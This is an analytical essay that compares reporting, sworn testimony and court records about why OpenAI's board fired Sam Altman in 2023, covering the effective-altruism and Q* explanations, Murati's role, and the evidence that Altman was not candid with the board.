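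The Journal's reporters began their argument with a division inside AI companies between employees who accepted effective altruism's ideas and those who did not. Believers thought that carefully developed AI could bring a golden age and that failure could be catastrophic. Among OpenAI's directors, Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with the movement, which also gave money to her research centre. McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, an effective altruist charity. Sutskever had no such post, but people familiar with the dispute said that he had clashed with Altman over safety concerns similar to the movement's. They cast three of the four votes to fire Altman. In the subheading, the Journal presented the firing as a sign of the movement's influence and Altman's return as a sign of its limits.

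D'Angelo doesn't fit neatly into an account that explains the firing by effective altruism. The board needed his vote, and the Journal tied him to neither the movement nor the clash over safety. Whatever persuaded him may have persuaded the others too. Sutskever doesn't fit neatly either, because plenty of people who fear advanced AI have nothing to do with effective altruism. Fifty interviews are a good basis for describing a movement, but few of those people can have known why four directors voted as they did.

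The directors had told the staff on Sunday that neither product safety nor the pace of development was the reason for the firing. They knew their own motives, but they also had reason to avoid looking like activists. OpenAI told the Journal that effective altruism was not among its values. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's executives had wanted to distance the company from the movement even before the firing, and a company's values show little about its directors' motives.

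In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz later called the explanation "a false narrative largely spread by Altman's allies" and by people hostile to anyone worried about AI. He argued that the directors fired Altman for misleading them and mistreating staff, and he relied heavily on later reporting by the Journal's Keach Hagey. In his account, the movement mattered only because Altman's fear of it helped motivate the attempt to remove Toner.

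The reconstruction partly supports the charge. It reports that Altman felt people "overly concerned with safety and influenced by effective altruism" had taken over the board, so he held this view before the Journal published its feature. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications manager who advised him that weekend, has insisted that rogue effective altruists staged a coup. But people can spread a story because they believe it, and Mowshowitz doesn't show that McMillan and Seetharaman got the story from Altman's allies. Mowshowitz also shares the fear that AI could kill everyone, which gives him a reason to want the safety camp cleared of blame.

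A weaker version of the Journal's reading has much in its favour. Two directors did have ties to the movement. The paper that set Altman against Toner was about safety, and the board's eventual choice as interim CEO favoured slower development. Directors who think a technology could be catastrophic will tolerate less evasiveness from the person building it. The movement's ideas may therefore have raised the standard of honesty to which Toner and McCauley held Altman, without being the reason he failed to meet it. This is not enough to support the article's broader picture of a contest between people who trust markets and people who trust ethics and reason.

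### The rival report about Q*

Soon after the effective altruism article appeared, Reuters offered a more dramatic explanation for the firing. Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023), in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, reported that several staff researchers had written to the directors about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The discovery was an algorithm known as Q* ("Q star"). Two people familiar with the matter called the letter and the algorithm a key development before the firing. According to CJR, Q* seemed to let OpenAI's model do basic mathematics without outside help, which some observers took as a step towards AI that could reason like a person.

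Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources described it as one item on a longer list of grievances. Many readers were ready to believe more than that, because the board's silence had left people guessing. Elon Musk, for example, had said at a conference that he suspected OpenAI had discovered something dangerous. Within about a week, CJR reported that a number of sources doubted both that the advance was so large and that it, or any secrecy about it, had led to Altman's removal.

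The Journal's feature and the Reuters report both traced the firing to a fear of dangerous AI, an explanation that the board's Sunday memo contradicts. The Journal's version is better supported because anyone could check the directors' affiliations, whereas Reuters relied on two unnamed people and a letter its reporters had not read to link Q* to the firing.

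## What named accounts and sworn testimony later showed

In November 2023 the directors would not explain themselves, so readers had to choose between theories about effective altruism, Q* and the like. Toner began to explain the decision in the Journal within three weeks of the firing. Over the next two and a half years, named people, several of them under oath, told much more of the story to lawyers, reporters and finally a court.

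### Toner's interview with the Journal

The Journal published its interview with Toner, *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, on December 7, 2023, and Kanebridge News also ran it. Toner said the directors had fired Altman because they did not trust him, not over safety. The board had told staff much the same in its Sunday memo, but now a director was saying it under her own name. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, also quoted Toner's post on X that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

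This counts against the Journal's own feature on effective altruism, published two weeks earlier. Toner had reasons to play down the movement's influence. She had been distancing herself from it for some years, and Khosla had publicly blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". But witnesses without those reasons later gave similar explanations.

Toner declined to give examples of Altman's conduct. The article's one detailed example, from people familiar with the situation, was Altman's attempt to have her removed after the dispute over her paper. These people said the directors compared notes on their separate talks with him and discovered that he had misrepresented a colleague's view. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner made the accusation herself in May 2024, saying Altman had lied to directors to push her out.

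Toner also gave more detail about the exchange with a company lawyer that had prompted her remark about collapse being "consistent with the mission". She said the lawyer claimed that "it would be illegal for us not to resign immediately", which she took as an "intimidation tactic".

Sutskever, who was at the meeting, remembered it a little differently when lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned him in 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that the executives had warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that Toner had replied even more bluntly than the lawyer's question suggested. He did not mention a legal threat. He and Toner have therefore both confirmed her remark, but only Toner has confirmed that a legal threat provoked it. Sutskever added that his own answer at the time was "definitely 'No'".

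### WilmerHale's review

WilmerHale, the law firm that Taylor and Summers had hired, finished its review in March 2024. Its lawyers had interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI wrote in its summary that the firm had found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, and that the directors' Friday post "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales".

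That supports the directors' claim that they had given their real reason, but the summary does not address whether Altman misled them. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", so each side could quote the review in its favour. The two findings are compatible because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not oblige it to.

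The firm also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company. The Journal's sources had said in December that the staff's willingness to leave surprised the directors.

OpenAI added concern about statements to investors, customers or business partners to the list of causes that the board had ruled out in 2023. The Journal had reported the SEC's inquiry into possible misstatements to investors a month earlier. But WilmerHale's finding was about the directors' motives and left open whether anyone had misled investors.

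Outsiders cannot check any of this against the evidence. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) said the lawyers submitted a report that OpenAI did not publish. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, claims that there was no written report, only oral briefings to Taylor and Summers. An unsigned summary is weak support for so serious a claim. But Taylor and Summers, who received the findings, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and the public has only OpenAI's version of those findings.

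In that version, OpenAI wrote that the old board had believed firing Altman would "mitigate internal management challenges", a phrase that meant little to most readers at the time. A year later, Hagey explained what those challenges were.

### Murati's part in the firing

On March 28, 2025, the Journal published Hagey's article *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, taken from *The Optimist*, her then-forthcoming book about Altman. The article contradicted the Journal's earlier portrayal of Murati.

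According to Hagey's later account, Murati gave the directors many of their examples of Altman's dishonesty. In 2023 she had looked like his ally, because she was at his house the day after the board promoted her and she negotiated for his return. The directors, at the time, supposedly could not produce a single example.

According to Al-Sibai's summary in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, the crisis began when Sutskever, who rarely called Toner, phoned her and suggested that she talk to Murati. Murati told Toner that Altman had brought a human resources representative to their one-on-one meetings for weeks, until she promised to keep certain information from the board. Murati also complained that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman. According to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, the directors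 removed Brockman from the board because of that complaint, a decision they had not explained in 2023.

Sutskever confirmed much of this on October 1, 2025, in a deposition (sworn testimony recorded before a trial) for Musk v. Altman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business. Sutskever testified that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He thought he had probably shown her the final version, but could not definitely remember doing so.

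The directors therefore did have examples on November 17. The executives said they were told on the Friday call that Altman was too deft for the board to cite one. They may have reported that excuse correctly, but it was untrue.

The directors had told Murati of their decision only the night before, according to GeekWire. They were counting on her support, and they kept their public explanation short partly because the details would have exposed her as a source. She soon joined the executives who were demanding those details. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's account, Murati and her colleagues gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would quit if they did neither.

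Murati was therefore asking for an explanation that depended heavily on her own complaints, though she may not have realised it. Mowshowitz points out that the directors did not tell even Murati why they had fired Altman, and that a wish to protect her cannot explain this. Other executives were often in the room, and the directors had also cited legal reasons for their silence, but neither would have prevented them from speaking privately to the woman they had just put in charge.

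Jurors watched Murati's recorded testimony on May 6, 2026. Her concern, she said, was that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she also accused him of pitting executives against one another and undermining her as technology chief. But she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and she had pressed the board for a fuller justification because she feared the company was about to "completely" blow up. (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) has her accusing Musk, not Altman, of "creating chaos". This is probably a slip, since Musk had left years before the events she described.)

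The Decoder concluded from Hagey's article that Murati had played a central role in the events leading to the firing. That is fair if it means she supplied the evidence. Nothing in her testimony suggests that she wanted the firing, and employees often complain about a boss without wanting him dismissed. The Journal accurately described her weekend in 2023 but left out the months before it.

Sources on Altman's side would not have filled that gap, because most of them could not have known about Sutskever's memo. His friends and investors could describe the calls and the crowd at his house, but only a handful of people had read the memo. Sutskever sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions with the outside directors "disappear".

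Any of Altman's supporters who learned of Murati's complaints had good reason to keep quiet. Investors could dismiss Toner and McCauley as outsiders with strange beliefs, but not the company's chief technology officer. Her complaints would have made the board's charge credible and undermined the appearance of a united management, which was Altman's best argument for coming back. Murati herself was by then working for his return, and the directors had decided not to disclose what she had told them. The Journal's reporters could have interviewed a dozen more of Altman's supporters and heard the same incomplete story, told in good faith.

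### A pattern of behaviour

Toner's testimony, also on video, matched what the board's unnamed defenders had told the Journal in 2023. "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause," she said (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Several examples are now public, though the evidence for them varies.

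| Subject | Complaint about Altman | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | He did not tell the board beforehand | Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of it on social media. Altman said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but conceded that he probably sent no email about the release (GeekWire) |
| Additions to GPT-4, winter 2022 | He told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three; Toner later learned it had approved one | Hagey's article (*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*) |
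| Test of GPT-4 in India | He did not tell the board that Microsoft had run it without the committee's approval | Hagey's article (*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*) |
| OpenAI Startup Fund, $175 million | He did not tell the board that he personally owned it | Hagey's article. Altman said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons (Mowshowitz) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | He told Murati that the legal department had cleared the model to skip a safety review; the company's top lawyer denied saying so | Murati's testimony (Futurism) and Hagey's article |
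| Toner's seat on the board | He told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, which McCauley had not said | Hagey's article (Mowshowitz); Toner made the broader accusation publicly |

Half of these complaints involve a safety review, which readers of Hagey's article have interpreted in opposite ways. The Decoder thought her account added weight to reports that safety was central to the firing, while Mowshowitz thought it proved that safety was not. In each case, the complaint was that Altman had misinformed someone about a review or kept quiet about it, which supports Mowshowitz. But according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was bad for the safe development of AI, so at least one director did not separate Altman's conduct from safety.

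The deposition also helps explain D'Angelo's vote, which the effective altruism article could not, since he had no known ties to the movement. Sutskever said that D'Angelo had most likely asked him to prepare the memo, and that D'Angelo had wanted to know whether Sutskever had screenshots. D'Angelo was thus looking for evidence about Altman's honesty before the vote.

Sutskever had taken much of that evidence from Murati without checking it. His memo alleged that Altman's previous employer, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, citing a conversation with Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not ask the lawyer Jason Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. Asked why he had not checked a claim about Brockman with Brockman, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me."

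Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, which fits WilmerHale's finding that there was no full inquiry. Mowshowitz presumes that Murati was also a source for Hagey's article. If she was, the memo, the article and the testimony about GPT-4 Turbo all rely on her account, though the screenshots give it some independent support.

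Altman was not alone in wanting Toner off the board in the dispute over her paper. Sutskever had at one point supported her removal, and he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper. The remaining claim against Altman is that he misrepresented McCauley's opinion.

Sutskever told the court that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing. Al-Sibai, summarising Hagey, writes that Sutskever waited "for years", but his testimony does not support that. The reason he gave for signing the employee letter was to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, not Anna Brockman's plea in the lobby.

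Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested another motive by asking whether Sutskever had worried about losing his shares. Sutskever said he had not. The question was reasonable, since his stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, but nobody has produced evidence against his answer. Sutskever also confirmed that he had written the memo's accusation of lying. He reversed his position because of what the firing would do to OpenAI, and he did not say the accusation had been false.

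Altman testified on May 12, 2026, that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of "misunderstandings". He called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said he had not been aware of some of the accusations, which is plausible given WilmerHale's finding that the directors gave him no chance to respond. But the board had accused him only of not being consistently candid, and a chief executive can leave directors badly informed without meaning to deceive them. A misunderstanding could explain the silence about ChatGPT's launch more easily than it could explain the opinion he is said to have attributed to McCauley.

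### What Microsoft knew and did

Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation for the firing beyond the public statement. He called the board's handling of it "amateur city", according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. His testimony matches what he told television interviewers in 2023.

Microsoft's executives, however, suspected a personal conflict. On the Sunday morning, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told colleagues that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss", according to an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). Nadella testified that there may have been some "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Neither man had heard the directors' evidence. A reporter who spoke to people around Microsoft that weekend could easily have heard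 that the crisis was a personal feud.

The Journal had reported that Nadella and Altman began planning a new division at Microsoft on the Friday. Court exhibits confirm that the plan existed well before Microsoft announced it. At 7:42 on Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea." At 8:25 that evening he passed on word from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the papers for a new subsidiary were ready to file on Monday. The American Bazaar reports that the legal work took less than 24 hours. Nadella confirmed that absorbing OpenAI's team would have cost about $25 billion, mostly to match pay and promised shares. The messages do not show whether the two men had discussed the idea on Friday, so that detail still depends on the Journal's unnamed sources.

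In his deposition, Nadella said hiring Altman was "definitely not my preferred thing". A person familiar with his thinking had told the Journal the same in 2023. Nadella also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, but the Journal had written only that Microsoft was helping to organise it, and the exhibits support that.

On Tuesday, November 21, Altman consulted Nadella, Scott and Smith by text about who should sit on the new board. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Altman then proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers "too risky", and Altman answered, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". The Journal's 2023 profile had presented Summers as a choice meant to repair relations, but Altman, at least, accepted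 him grudgingly.

Nadella stressed that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it, according to GeekWire. The board was legally free to ignore him, but doing so risked losing its staff to his new subsidiary. GeekWire notes that the filings are a partial record selected to support Musk's case, so they may make Microsoft's influence look greater than it was.

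### Altman's investments and the verdict

The Startup Fund gives a concrete basis for the unease about Altman's outside ventures that the Journal reported in 2023, although the complaint about the fund concerned undisclosed ownership, not the use of OpenAI's technology. The Journal returned to his outside investments in 2026, and Molo questioned him about them in court. Altman confirmed that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, so the Journal's 2023 statement that he had no equity was accurate only for direct holdings. It is still unclear how much his other ventures influenced the directors, and Toner did not list them separately when she described the pattern.

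On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, so it did not rule on whether Altman had deceived him. Jurors had heard about the firing because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, but neither OpenAI nor Altman's critics can cite the verdict as a finding on whether he was candid with the board in 2023.
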